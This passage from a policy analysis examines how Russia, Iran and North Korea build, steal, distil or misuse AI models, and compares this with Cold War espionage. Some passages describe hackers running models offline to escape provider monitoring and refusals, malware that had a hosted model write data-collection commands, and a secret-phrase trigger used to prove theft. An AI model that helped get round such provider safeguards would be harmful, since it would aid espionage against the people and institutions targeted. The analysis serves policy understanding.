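The reproduction requirement is the hardest for developers who start from Qwen to meet. Yandex can repeat its own additional training, but it cannot recreate the weights it started from because Alibaba has not published their training data. Alice AI therefore looks like a "national" model at best. GigaChat is the obvious candidate for "sovereign" status, since Sber controls both the training and the data. Using a design from DeepSeek's published papers should not disqualify it if Sber can repeat the whole process itself. The Russian software executive Natalya Kasperskaya complained that the law would cement the dominance of Sber and Yandex.

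Neither label indicates quality, and a developer could meet every requirement with a model two years out of date. The government does check content, and a model must comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", a phrase the Kremlin also uses to justify censorship.

Sber's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters in June 2026 that the bank was also looking for customers abroad, among countries that want their own AI but cannot afford to build it. He admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones. Sber had said in May that it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat, so its sovereign model may come to depend on foreign hardware.

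### Iran's platform and Persian models

Iran has nothing comparable to GigaChat. Its main government project is a national AI platform, and officials showed a prototype in March 2025. The developers used open-source software so that the platform could keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet. Officials planned to release a public version in March 2026. Iran was at war during 2026, and no independent test of the platform's abilities is widely known.

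A prototype is weak evidence of what Iran can build. A government can give local companies a useful service by offering published models through a Persian website, but this does not bring it much closer to training its own model. The promise that the platform would work offline is more believable, because open models can run without an internet connection.

Iranian researchers have also adapted foreign models to Persian. Early versions of Llama, a family of open models from the American company Meta, were slow and inaccurate in Persian because they were trained on little Persian text and split Persian words into many small pieces. In January 2024, researchers at the University of Tehran presented PersianMind, which they built from Llama 2 by adding 10,000 Persian tokens to its vocabulary and training it further on nearly two billion tokens of Persian text. On a test of Persian reading comprehension,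 it did about as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first public version of ChatGPT.

That was a good result for a small university team, but GPT-3.5 was more than a year old by then, and OpenAI had since released GPT-4. Sber planned to train its flagship, GigaChat 4, on about 10,000 times as many tokens as PersianMind's additional training used. Later in 2024, the Part AI Research Center in Tehran released Dorna, a tuned version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.

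It makes little sense to state Iran's lag in months, because there is no publicly known Iranian model, trained from scratch and close to GigaChat's size, to compare with the leading models. Iranian developers know how to improve an open model's Persian, but newer open models need less of this work because they handle Persian better from the start.

### North Korea

North Korean scientists publish little on AI. By one count, they published 161 papers from 2017 to 2023, about 23 a year, while Chinese researchers publish tens of thousands a year. The North Korean work includes a program for simulating artillery battles, methods for monitoring nuclear reactors, and software that checked whether people were wearing masks during the pandemic. These projects need some knowledge of machine learning but very little compute, and none resembles training a large language model.

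The number of papers probably understates what North Korea knows, because the country has strong reasons to keep its military research secret. But training a large model takes more than a few good scientists, and no outside observer has reported such a training run there.

The best evidence of how North Korea uses language models comes from its hackers. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported signs that Kimsuky, one of the main espionage groups in the Reconnaissance General Bureau, had set up language models on its own machines. Genians found traces of free programs for running published models offline. It linked the activity to North Korea partly through the vocabulary and spelling in the hackers' files.

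The hackers had also connected a model to a system that searches their own documents and gives the model the relevant ones, according to Asia Business Daily's *Genian Analyzes North Korea's Kimsuky AI Attack Activities*. A group that steals large numbers of documents could use this to find the important information in them. Genians thinks Kimsuky wants to use AI at every stage of its operations, from writing malicious software to analysing data, but is still learning how.

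Genians found no evidence that Kimsuky had trained a model of its own, according to The Hacker News' *Kimsuky Builds Offline AI Stack* (2026). This is one company's analysis of one group's machines, so it doesn't rule out a secret training project elsewhere in North Korea. But the finding fits everything else publicly known, and a hacking group has little reason to train a model when it can download one.

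Running a model offline lets spies avoid monitoring by the company behind a public chatbot, which can see their requests, refuse them and close their accounts. In 2025 Genians described an email in which Kimsuky had used a fake South Korean military identity card to get people to open a malicious file. Genians presumed that the hackers had made the card's image with AI, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025). Public AI services normally refuse to produce such documents.

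The disadvantage is that the hackers need their own hardware. Sber's example set-up for GigaChat 4 has 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips with 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Smaller models can run on an ordinary computer but are less capable. Kimsuky's real distance from the frontier therefore depends on which models its machines can run, which is not publicly known.

### Foreign models in Russian and Iranian operations

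Russian and Iranian services also use models from abroad. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that targeted the Ukrainian government and linked it, with moderate confidence, to a GRU hacking group. The malware sent requests to a Qwen model hosted by the American company Hugging Face, and the model wrote commands for collecting information and documents from the victims' computers.

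The case was one of the first of its kind, but the model's task was not very difficult. A competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance, although commands that vary may be harder for security software to recognise. The GRU's hackers also depended on an American company that could cut off their access. Analysts of the war in Ukraine have reported that the Russian military also uses Qwen and DeepSeek, and it can avoid that dependence by running the published weights on its own computers.

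Iranian hackers have relied heavily on American chatbots. Google said in January 2025 that Iranian groups used its Gemini models more than any other government-backed hackers it had observed. They used Gemini to research defence organisations and known software flaws, and to write more convincing messages to their targets. Google found that such groups became more productive but did not gain new abilities.

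Iran has used ChatGPT for propaganda as well. In August 2024 OpenAI closed a group of accounts that an Iranian operation was using to write articles and social media comments, some of them about the American presidential election. Although AI had made the propaganda easier to write, most of the posts OpenAI identified got few or no likes, shares or comments.

Recorded Future similarly concluded that AI sped up Iran's existing methods in the 2026 war without creating new ones. Much of this work is translation, routine programming and writing emails, for which a free model several months old is usually good enough.

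## What stolen AI technology supplies and what it leaves out

A free model is good enough for most of what Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers do with AI, so stealing from an AI company makes sense only if the theft brings something a download does not. That depends on what the thief takes. A thief can start using stolen weights within days, but an AI chip design is useless to a country without a factory that can make the chip.

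| Stolen item | What it gives at once | What else the thief needs | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy of the model | Chips for inference and a few engineers | Until free models catch up, about 3 to 10 months after the model's release |
| Training code | Programs for running a large training job | Data, a cluster like the owner's, and engineers who can adapt the code | Perhaps a year or two |
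| Algorithmic secrets | Ways to get more from the same compute | Chips for experiments and for a new training run | Often only months, until rivals rediscover or publish them |
| Training data | Text, worked examples and exercises for a new model | Code, engineers and all the compute for training | Years for ordinary text, less for examples that older models wrote |
| Model outputs | Good answers in a chosen field | A capable model to train on them, chips and engineers | Months, until a better model can supply better answers |
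| Chip designs | Nothing usable | A factory that can make advanced chips | A few years |

The range for weights comes from measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The other times are rough estimates.

### Why weights are the easiest to use

A model's weights are the end product of its training. A stolen copy works exactly as well as the original, and the owner has already paid for the chips, data and failed experiments behind it. RAND's 2024 report, which introduced its five-level security scale, gave this as a main reason for concentrating on weights. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rumour that GPT-4's training data filled more than 10 terabytes. A rival trying to reproduce such a model needs that kind of money and data, plus the developer's unpublished methods, whereas a thief with the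 weights needs only chips to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together.

Not knowing the model's architecture is unlikely to delay a thief for long. Many employees have to know it, and RAND thinks an outsider might work it out from the structure of the weights. A weights file usually groups the numbers into blocks with names and dimensions, from which an expert can infer much of the design.

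RAND also had a practical reason to focus on weights: they are easier to defend than a developer's other secrets, because the file is large and few employees need to copy all of it. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public websites or commercial sellers.

The best-known leak of a leading model shows how little a recipient needs to run and adapt one. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of LLaMA, its first large open model, with approved researchers only. Someone posted them online about a week later. A programmer soon had the smallest version running on a laptop, and hobbyists were adapting the model within weeks. But the next big improvement came from Meta, which trained Llama 2 and released it that July.

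### Running a stolen model

A stolen model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill about a terabyte of memory on the chips that run it. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, so the thief would need two servers. Eight of the newer H200 chips have 1,128 gigabytes, which is just enough to hold the model but leaves little room for the text it is working on.

Serving many people takes more. Suppose a million people use the model as a chatbot and each gets through 5,000 tokens a day, or about 3,750 words:

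1,000,000 × 5,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 58,000 tokens a second

If each server handles 2,000 tokens a second, the job takes 29 servers, with 232 chips in total. People ask more questions in the daytime than at night, so the thief might need two or three times as many to avoid delays.

The assumed 2,000 tokens a second is a reasonable guess for a small team with a few machines, though it is probably too low for a skilled operator. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that each of its eight-chip servers generated about 14,800 tokens a second, running models with 671 billion weights. At that speed, four servers would be enough on average. But DeepSeek spread each copy of the model over as many as 18 servers and wrote much of the software itself, so a small team could not expect to match that speed.

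The cost is modest either way. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so serving the million users would cost at most $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year.

AI agents use far more tokens than people do because they work through long tasks and reread their notes and files at every step. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes that each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in a set of requests mostly for agent work. At the lower figure, an agent that made a hundred exchanges a day would use a million tokens, the same as 200 of the chatbot users combined.

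| Use | Tokens a day | Tokens a second | Servers needed | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million chatbot users | 5 billion | 58,000 | 29 | 232 |
| A thousand agents | 1 billion | 12,000 | 6 | 48 |
| A million agents | 1 trillion | 11.6 million | 5,800 | 46,000 |

The last row is probably too high, because much of what an agent reads is text it has already processed, and servers can store and reuse that work. Real usage figures also suggest that the estimate is too high. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for its customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. At 2,000 tokens a second per server, that would take nearly two million chips, far more than such a company is likely to have. But even a tenth of the table's figure for a million agents is still several thousand chips. Chips are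 also getting harder to find. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

So even a poor state could run a stolen frontier model for selected tasks. Six servers would let an intelligence service keep a thousand AI agents searching foreign software for flaws or sorting through stolen documents. But the state could not give every company and ministry an agent or make money selling access abroad. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price, because OpenAI has far more chips and spreads its costs over far more customers.

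### Why weights do not show how to train the next model

A weights file does not contain the training data, the order in which it was used, the settings for each stage of training or a record of failed experiments. Banerjee therefore expects a thief to learn little about AI research from the weights alone.

Open-weight models are a good test of this claim because anyone can examine their weights without stealing them. Yandex had the weights of Qwen-2.5 and built a product on them, but when it wanted a better model, it started again from Alibaba's next release, Qwen3. If Yandex could have learned from the weights how to train a successor, it would have had less reason to wait for Alibaba.

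Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on a company's internal documents, because a thief could query the stolen copy about the company's methods. A reader of Banerjee's post doubted this, arguing that current frontier models do not reveal how their developers trained them and probably were never trained on that information. The doubt seems reasonable for models sold to the public, but it is weaker for a model adapted to help a company's own researchers, which would be more useful if its training covered their methods.

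A bigger problem for the argument is that a thief rarely has to choose between the weights, the code and the secret methods. Banerjee points out that an attacker skilled enough to steal the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too. The argument should therefore cover what a thief could do with all three.

Stolen methods would certainly help, because the thief could skip many failed experiments and would know which ideas work at full scale. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which asks how developers with little compute might compete, points out that a developer who learned all of a rival's methods on the day of a release would still need a new training run. The article assumes this would take about three months, during which the rival would keep improving. It also finds that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments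 than for final training runs, even though they can copy many ideas from others, so copying evidently leaves a lot to test.

A better method also multiplies the compute a developer already has, so it is worth less to a developer with few chips. If a stolen technique makes training three times as efficient, a thief with 1% of the owner's compute can do what would have taken 3% of it with the old methods. Epoch AI doubts that copied methods can make up for even a tenfold gap in compute, which is roughly the gap between Anthropic and the smaller Chinese developers.

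Many AI secrets don't last long. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team came close to reproducing it from limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. A country that steals such a method gains those months only if it has the chips and people to use it immediately.

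Stolen training code is also of limited use, because it is written for a particular kind of chip and data centre, and the engineers who fix it when it fails stay with the owner. Training data keeps its value longer, because ordinary text does not go out of date quickly. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that a shortage of good data drives China's independent developers to copy the answers of American models, while developers inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. Stolen data could therefore help a developer such as Sber, but it would do little for a country that has nobody to train a model on it.

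Chip designs are the furthest from immediate use. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes former American official Matt Pottinger telling Congress that China's main obstacle in AI was its lack of access to advanced chips and its inability to make them at scale. China has a far larger chip industry than Russia or Iran. If it still cannot make enough of these chips, taking Google's processor secrets to Tehran does not bring Iran much closer to having any.

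### How quickly a stolen model loses its advantage

Russia, Iran and North Korea can all download open models, so the value of a stolen closed model is how much better it is than the best open one, and that lasts only until open models catch up. If open models take four months to match a newly released closed model, and a thief needs two months after the release to steal it and get it running, the thief has two months of use before a free model is as good.

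The advantage also shrinks during that time. Epoch AI found that the average gap between open and closed models in the first part of 2026 was 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Call this gap *G*. If open models improve steadily, the total benefit, in index points multiplied by months, is the area of a triangle:

½ × G × (L − s)² ÷ L

A thief who had the model running on release day would get ½ × 8 × 4² ÷ 4 = 16 point-months. A thief who started two months later would get only 4, so a delay of half the lag removes three quarters of the benefit.

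The lead disappears in jumps, when someone publishes a new model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro had replaced it as the company's best open model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists three versions of GLM, the main model of Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), from February, June and August. Companies replace closed models at least as fast. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Fable 5.2 in about ten weeks. A thief who takes a few months to plan a break-in may well steal a model that has already been replaced.

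The value of stealing a closed model rather than using an open one depends on the task. Researchers often measure models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla estimates from such data that open models trail by 4.4 months and that the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. A closed model can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. If the closed model can complete a task that would take a person 12 hours, the open one can complete a task of about seven hours. Both could do a job that takes a person an afternoon, so stealing the closed model would gain very little there.

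Open models lag further behind the frontier in hacking, which is probably what the three intelligence services would most want a stolen model for. Barry puts this lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the best of the open models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute. On that estimate, a thief who needed two months to start using a stolen model would have two to five months with a better hacking tool than anyone could download, enough time to break into many networks. Some of the benefit would outlast the lead, because a spy who gets into a network may stay there for years.

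A state can also rent access to a frontier model. The joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI describes a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", who sell Chinese customers access to American models that the companies do not offer in China. Russian or Iranian services could presumably use similar resellers. A stolen copy would be harder for the owner to monitor or cut off than rented access, but so would a downloaded model.

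Free models also limit what a thief could earn by selling stolen weights. Banerjee can imagine another government paying more than $100 million for them, but doubts they are worth that much when free models are only a couple of months behind. Publishing the weights would bring political trouble. The developer could also prove the theft if, for example, it had trained the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase.

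### Unreleased models and AI research

A model stolen before its public release would be worth much more. If the thief had a copy running three months before release, *s* would be −3 and the lead would last seven months. The formula then gives 49 point-months, three times the benefit of having the model on release day.

The theft of a model that can do AI research is a greater worry. The Cipher Brief argues that Chinese developers could use stolen internal models to build their own next generation and catch up permanently. Banerjee's hypothetical model, which makes research five times faster, could have the same effect. If so, the obsolescence of stolen models would matter much less, because the thief would use the stolen model to build a replacement.

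Stolen weights normally can't replace any researchers, but copies of this model could also do some of the work of AI researchers, whom these countries are short of. A government with only a few good AI scientists might gain more from these copies than a company that already employs thousands.

AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and programming and the other half waiting for results. An AI that does the thinking and programming five times as fast cuts the total time to 0.5 ÷ 5 + 0.5 = 0.6 of what it was, so research goes about 1.7 times as fast. A developer with fewer chips waits longer for results. If waiting takes up 80% of the time, the same AI makes research only about 1.2 times as fast. A stolen model might find ways to learn more from small experiments, which would increase these gains, but its original owner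 could use the same methods with many more chips.

The owner of a stolen model also keeps its own copy. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI's help with AI research was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. It thought the change could widen the lead of companies with more compute, because they can run more copies of their best models. A country that stole a model might therefore advance faster than before and still fall further behind. But this is far from certain, because a country that stole a strong research model and had a large supply of chips could become a serious competitor. China fits that description much better than Russia, Iran or North Korea.

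### Distillation

A developer can train on another model's answers without breaking into anything, because it only needs accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running nearly 29 million more through 25,000 accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

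Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Training on that much text takes fairly little compute. By the rule of six operations per active weight per token, a model with 32 billion active weights would need about 7.7 × 10²² operations to learn from 400 billion tokens, little more than 1% of what Epoch AI estimates Kimi K2.5 took. Epoch AI notes that far fewer tokens, about 4 billion, are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning skill to another model.

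But the developer needs a good model to start with. DeepSeek trained several sizes of Qwen on R1's answers, and the larger ones scored much higher on a set of difficult science questions. The version with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1. A developer can download the starting model, as Yandex does, but has to train a large one to get most of the benefit.

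Collecting the answers is the easier part of the engineers' work. They must also choose questions that bring out the skill they want, discard bad answers and mix the rest into their own training. Interconnects calls this "fundamentally a research problem", because answers from a stronger model sometimes make the weaker one worse. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory tells American companies to make the work harder by subtly altering their models' answers when they suspect distillation. It also says that the Chinese developers already have systems for detecting such changes. A well-organised team can work quickly, as MiniMax did when Anthropic released a new model during its campaign. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

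Some training cannot use another model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model has to learn from its own attempts, and Interconnects says that generating these takes most of the computing. The developer must provide its own computing for this stage. Anthropic similarly argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The company favors export controls on chips, so it has an interest in saying this, but the way reinforcement learning works independently supports the point.

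Opinions differ widely on how much distillation helps. The American agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper. Their advisory is careless about some details, such as its claim that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post, accepts that answers from frontier models are a very good way to start teaching a model to reason, but argues that losing them would not greatly hamper Chinese developers. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, favour sanctions on the companies involved but call the size of the effect unclear and disputed.

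Epoch AI, whose estimate falls in between, guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an American open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Savings on this scale could matter a great deal to Moonshot, which is already close to the frontier, but they would leave a developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute far behind.

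Russia, Iran and North Korea also get some of the benefit of campaigns they didn't run. According to the American agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot then published the weights, so a developer in Moscow or Tehran who downloads Kimi K3 gets whatever it learned from Claude without using fraudulent accounts or solving the research problem.

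## Absorptive capacity: why using stolen knowledge takes prior knowledge

Two developers can steal the same training code and get very different amounts of use from it. Sber's engineers, who have trained several large models, would probably recognise most of what an American training program does and could adapt the useful parts. A hacking group that has only run downloaded models would struggle to tell a clever method from a workaround for one company's faulty hardware. The two groups differ in absorptive capacity, which economists have studied mostly in companies that learn from competitors, though a few have studied it in espionage.

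### Cohen and Levinthal's formula

The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal applied the idea to companies in a 1989 article, which appears in full as an appendix to Aghion and Jaravel's *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*. Many economists had treated public knowledge as nearly free to anyone nearby, like a radio signal. Cohen and Levinthal replied that it is cheap only for companies that have already paid to understand it. Research gives a company its own discoveries, but it also gives the company the ability to use other people's. They wrote this as:

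zᵢ = Mᵢ + γᵢ × (θ × ΣMⱼ + T)

- zᵢ is the new knowledge that company *i* gains.
- Mᵢ is the company's own investment in research.
- ΣMⱼ is the research of all the other companies in the industry, added together.
- θ (theta) is the share of that research that leaks out, from 0 to 1.
- T is useful knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities.
- γᵢ (gamma) is the company's absorptive capacity, the share of the available outside knowledge that it can use, also from 0 to 1. It rises with the company's own research, but each extra unit of research raises it by less.

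Cohen and Levinthal's formula applies easily to espionage, though they were not writing about it. A successful spy raises θ, the share of others' knowledge that becomes available to the thief, but does not directly raise γ, the share of that knowledge the thief can absorb and use.

Suppose the rest of an industry does 1,000 units of research, 30% of which normally leaks out, and universities add 200 units. The pool of available research is 0.3 × 1,000 + 200 = 500 units. A thief who gets 90% of the rivals' research has a pool of 0.9 × 1,000 + 200 = 1,100 units.

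| | Own research (M) | Absorptive capacity (γ) | Knowledge gained without theft | Knowledge gained with theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong developer | 100 | 0.6 | 100 + 0.6 × 500 = 400 | 100 + 0.6 × 1,100 = 760 |
| Weak developer | 5 | 0.1 | 5 + 0.1 × 500 = 55 | 5 + 0.1 × 1,100 = 115 |

The strong developer gains 360 units from the theft and the weak one gains 60. The weak developer more than doubles its knowledge, a slightly larger proportional gain than the strong developer's. But the gap between them grows from 345 units to 645, even though both stole the same things.

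How much a company's own research matters depends on what it is trying to learn. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) says outside knowledge is harder to use when it is complex, builds on earlier findings, comes from a fast-moving field, has not been written down, or was created for someone else's needs. If using the knowledge takes no special expertise, any company can absorb nearly all of it, and prior research makes no difference.

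They tested the idea on 1,719 business units belonging to 318 American companies. They reasoned that if research helps companies learn, companies should do more of it where outside knowledge is harder to learn. Basic science is usually harder for a company to use than applied science because university scientists do not choose their subjects to suit the company. Companies did spend more on research in industries that relied on basic science. Although computer science was classed as an applied field, companies responded to it much as they did to basic science, perhaps because it was advancing so quickly.

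This evidence is indirect because it measures what companies spent, not what they learned. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, cite later supporting evidence from drug companies and from industries in thirteen mostly rich countries. They also found a flaw in the original model, in which a company's own research becomes more useful for learning as outside knowledge gets harder to absorb. This cannot hold at the extreme, because extra research would not help if nobody could absorb the knowledge. In their version, research helps learning most when the difficulty is moderate. A country that is very far from understanding a technology may therefore get little from a small research programme.

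### Falling behind a moving frontier

Absorptive capacity takes time to build, and a company can lose it. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never return to it, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout." The company no longer understands new developments well enough to see which ones matter, and catching up costs more each year. Yandex may be taking this risk by building its flagship models on Qwen, because its engineers get less practice at the earlier and more expensive part of training.

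Being behind has an advantage too, because a country with more to copy can improve faster. Aghion and Jaravel describe a model of economic growth that includes both imitation and innovation. The simplest case is a country that only imitates. Let *F* be productivity at the frontier and *A* the country's own, and suppose it closes a share *m* of the gap each year. Its productivity then grows at the rate:

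m × (F − A) ÷ A

If the frontier grows at a rate *g*, the country falls behind until it is growing at the same rate, and then the ratio stays fixed at:

F ÷ A = 1 + g ÷ m

If a country closes a fifth of its productivity gap with the leader each year, in an industry that improves by 3% a year, the leader ends up 1.15 times as productive. If the industry doubles its productivity every year, the leader ends up six times as productive. So a country that only copies can grow as fast as the leader indefinitely, but it stays much further behind in a field that moves as fast as AI.

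The result depends on *m* staying the same however far behind the country is. Other economists whose work Aghion and Jaravel review think *m* may fall as the gap widens, because a country needs more skilled workers to copy technology that is further beyond its own. In that case the gap can keep growing.

### When the thief has few chips

Cohen and Levinthal's formula adds a company's own research to what it learns from others. The value of stolen methods to a state with very few chips depends on how methods and chips combine, which the formula cannot show because it has no separate term for equipment.

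The scarcest input may alone determine output, just as a baker with flour for ten loaves gains nothing from extra yeast. Stolen methods would then be worthless to a state short of chips. Alternatively, methods may multiply what a state gets from its compute, as in the earlier example of a threefold gain in efficiency.

Suppose a thief's methods are a third as efficient as the owner's until it steals them. The table shows how much the thief can do compared with the owner.

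| Rule | Thief's chips, as a share of the owner's | Before the theft | After the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcest input sets the output | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Scarcest input sets the output | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Methods multiply compute | 1% | 0.33% | 1% |
| Methods multiply compute | 50% | 17% | 50% |

If stolen methods triple what a given number of chips can do, a thief with 1% of the owner's chips triples its capability but still has only one hundredth of the owner's, because the owner uses the same methods.

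Multiplying the inputs together describes AI training better than the scarcest-input rule does. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 beat GPT-4 with far less compute. If the scarcest input set the output, better methods could not have made up for having less compute. The scarcest-input rule does apply below certain thresholds. A developer whose chips lack the memory to hold a large model cannot train it, however good its methods are.

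Absorptive capacity matters under multiplication too, because a developer may understand only part of a stolen method. If the method multiplies compute by *E* for its owner, a rough estimate for the thief is:

effective compute = chips × (1 + γ × (E − 1))

With *E* = 3, the strong developer from the earlier example (γ = 0.6) makes its chips 2.2 times as productive, and the weak one (γ = 0.1) only 1.2 times.

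Capability does not rise in proportion to compute, so these figures are easier to interpret as time. If the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer with a hundredth of it is two years behind, and one with a three-hundredth is about two and a half years behind. Stealing and fully understanding the threefold improvement would therefore save nearly six months. That is a real gain, but the thief would have to keep stealing new methods to maintain it.

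### What East Germany gained from spying

The best measurement of what a state gains from stolen technology comes from East Germany. The Stasi, its ministry for state security, had many informants in Western companies and universities. An electronic index of the informants' scientific and technical reports survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the index to study East Germany's gains from 1970 to 1989.

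The index held 189,725 items from 2,968 informants, with the date, the source and keywords for each. Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 most common keywords to match items to 16 industrial sectors. They then compared the flow of stolen information with the gap between West and East German total factor productivity, which measures how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. In simplified form, they estimated:

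change in gap = *a* × stolen information + *b* × patent gap + *c* × starting gap + sector and year effects

They measured the information stolen over three years, relative to the sector's output, and the change in the gap over the next three. The patent term accounts for each country's open research. The estimate for *a* was −0.049, so more stolen information meant a smaller gap. A typical increase of 1.4 items per million euros of output cut the logarithm of the gap by about 0.07, which means the gap itself shrank by roughly 7%.

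The Stasi may have sent more spies into industries that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only the part of the information flow that they could predict from where informants already worked in 1970. The effect was slightly larger. They also tested whether the information East Germany stole predicted the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which never received it. They found no clear effect for 17 of those countries and a weak effect in the opposite direction for Luxembourg.

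The published version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) concludes that, without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If the ratio was 35%, for example, it would have been about 30%. The figure is uncertain, because the 2017 version implied an effect of only about 2% on the same measure. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, reports that the productivity gap would have been 9.5% bigger. All three figures suggest that spying narrowed the gap, but even the largest effect leaves East Germany far behind.

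Espionage helped most in sectors that were already close to the West German frontier. Cohen and Levinthal's formula for absorptive capacity predicts this finding, since engineers in those sectors knew enough to use what the spies brought them. The finding is not conclusive evidence for the formula, because the stronger sectors probably had better machines as well as better engineers. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality items, so the number of stolen documents is a poor measure of their value.

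East Germany was weak in electronics and stole a great deal from the West in that sector. About two thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson could classify concerned computers and electronics. They estimate that without the spying, the West German sector would have been 6.6 times as productive as the East German one in 1989. The actual ratio was about 5.2, so the spying helped considerably but left East German electronics far from competitive.

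The one-megabit memory chip shows how this happened. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, a large East German state company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the chip. Informants supplied chips and manufacturing information in 1988, and that September the company presented a sample to Erich Honecker, the country's leader. By then, Japanese companies had been mass-producing such chips for about two years. East Germany never made them in large numbers.

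Stealing may also have weakened East Germany's own research. Glitz and Meyersson found that sectors with more espionage tended to do less open research, as measured by patents. Suppose the strong developer in the earlier example relies on theft and cuts its own research from 100 units to 20, and its absorptive capacity drops from 0.6 to 0.25. Its total is then 20 + 0.25 × 1,100 = 295, less than the 400 it had before it stole anything. The historian Kristie Macrakis thinks something like this happened, and that the secrecy of the programme harmed East German science. Glitz and Meyersson disagree and call the espionage a success overall, because they estimate a net gain in productivity.

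More recent evidence also suggests that thieves often fail to get the full value of what they take. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied 164 publicly known cases of spying on American companies, about 80% of them for China's benefit. American exports in the affected industries fell by 60% over ten years, but Chinese exports in the same industries showed no net gain. Chinese companies may have used the technology to sell more at home, which export figures would not show. The study also leaves out thefts that prosecutors and journalists never discovered, probably including those by the most skilful thieves.

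### Soviet copies of IBM computers

The Soviet Union tried to copy an entire line of computers. In the 1960s its institutes built several good machines of their own, including the BESM-6, which went into production in 1968 and could do about a million operations a second. But the Soviet designs mostly could not run one another's programs. IBM had solved this problem with the System/360, announced in April 1964, whose small and large computers all ran the same software.

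At the end of 1967 the Soviet government ordered the development of a single family of computers, and by December 1969 officials had settled on copying IBM's System/360. They chose it mainly because a compatible computer could run the thousands of programs already written for IBM's machines. Several leading engineers objected, among them Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6.

East Germany had experience to draw on when using stolen technology. Glitz and Meyersson cite Macrakis's finding that by 1970 its engineers had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including an IBM 360. By 1973 the state company Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year, whereas IBM had installed several thousand System/360s by the end of 1966.

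The first computers in the Soviet ES series, which copied IBM's System/360, went into production in 1972. IBM had delivered its first System/360s in 1965, so the copies were about seven years behind. In 1970 IBM had also announced a successor, the System/370. The Soviet bloc's copies of that machine went into production from about 1977, some six years after IBM began deliveries, so a decade of copying had barely changed the lag.

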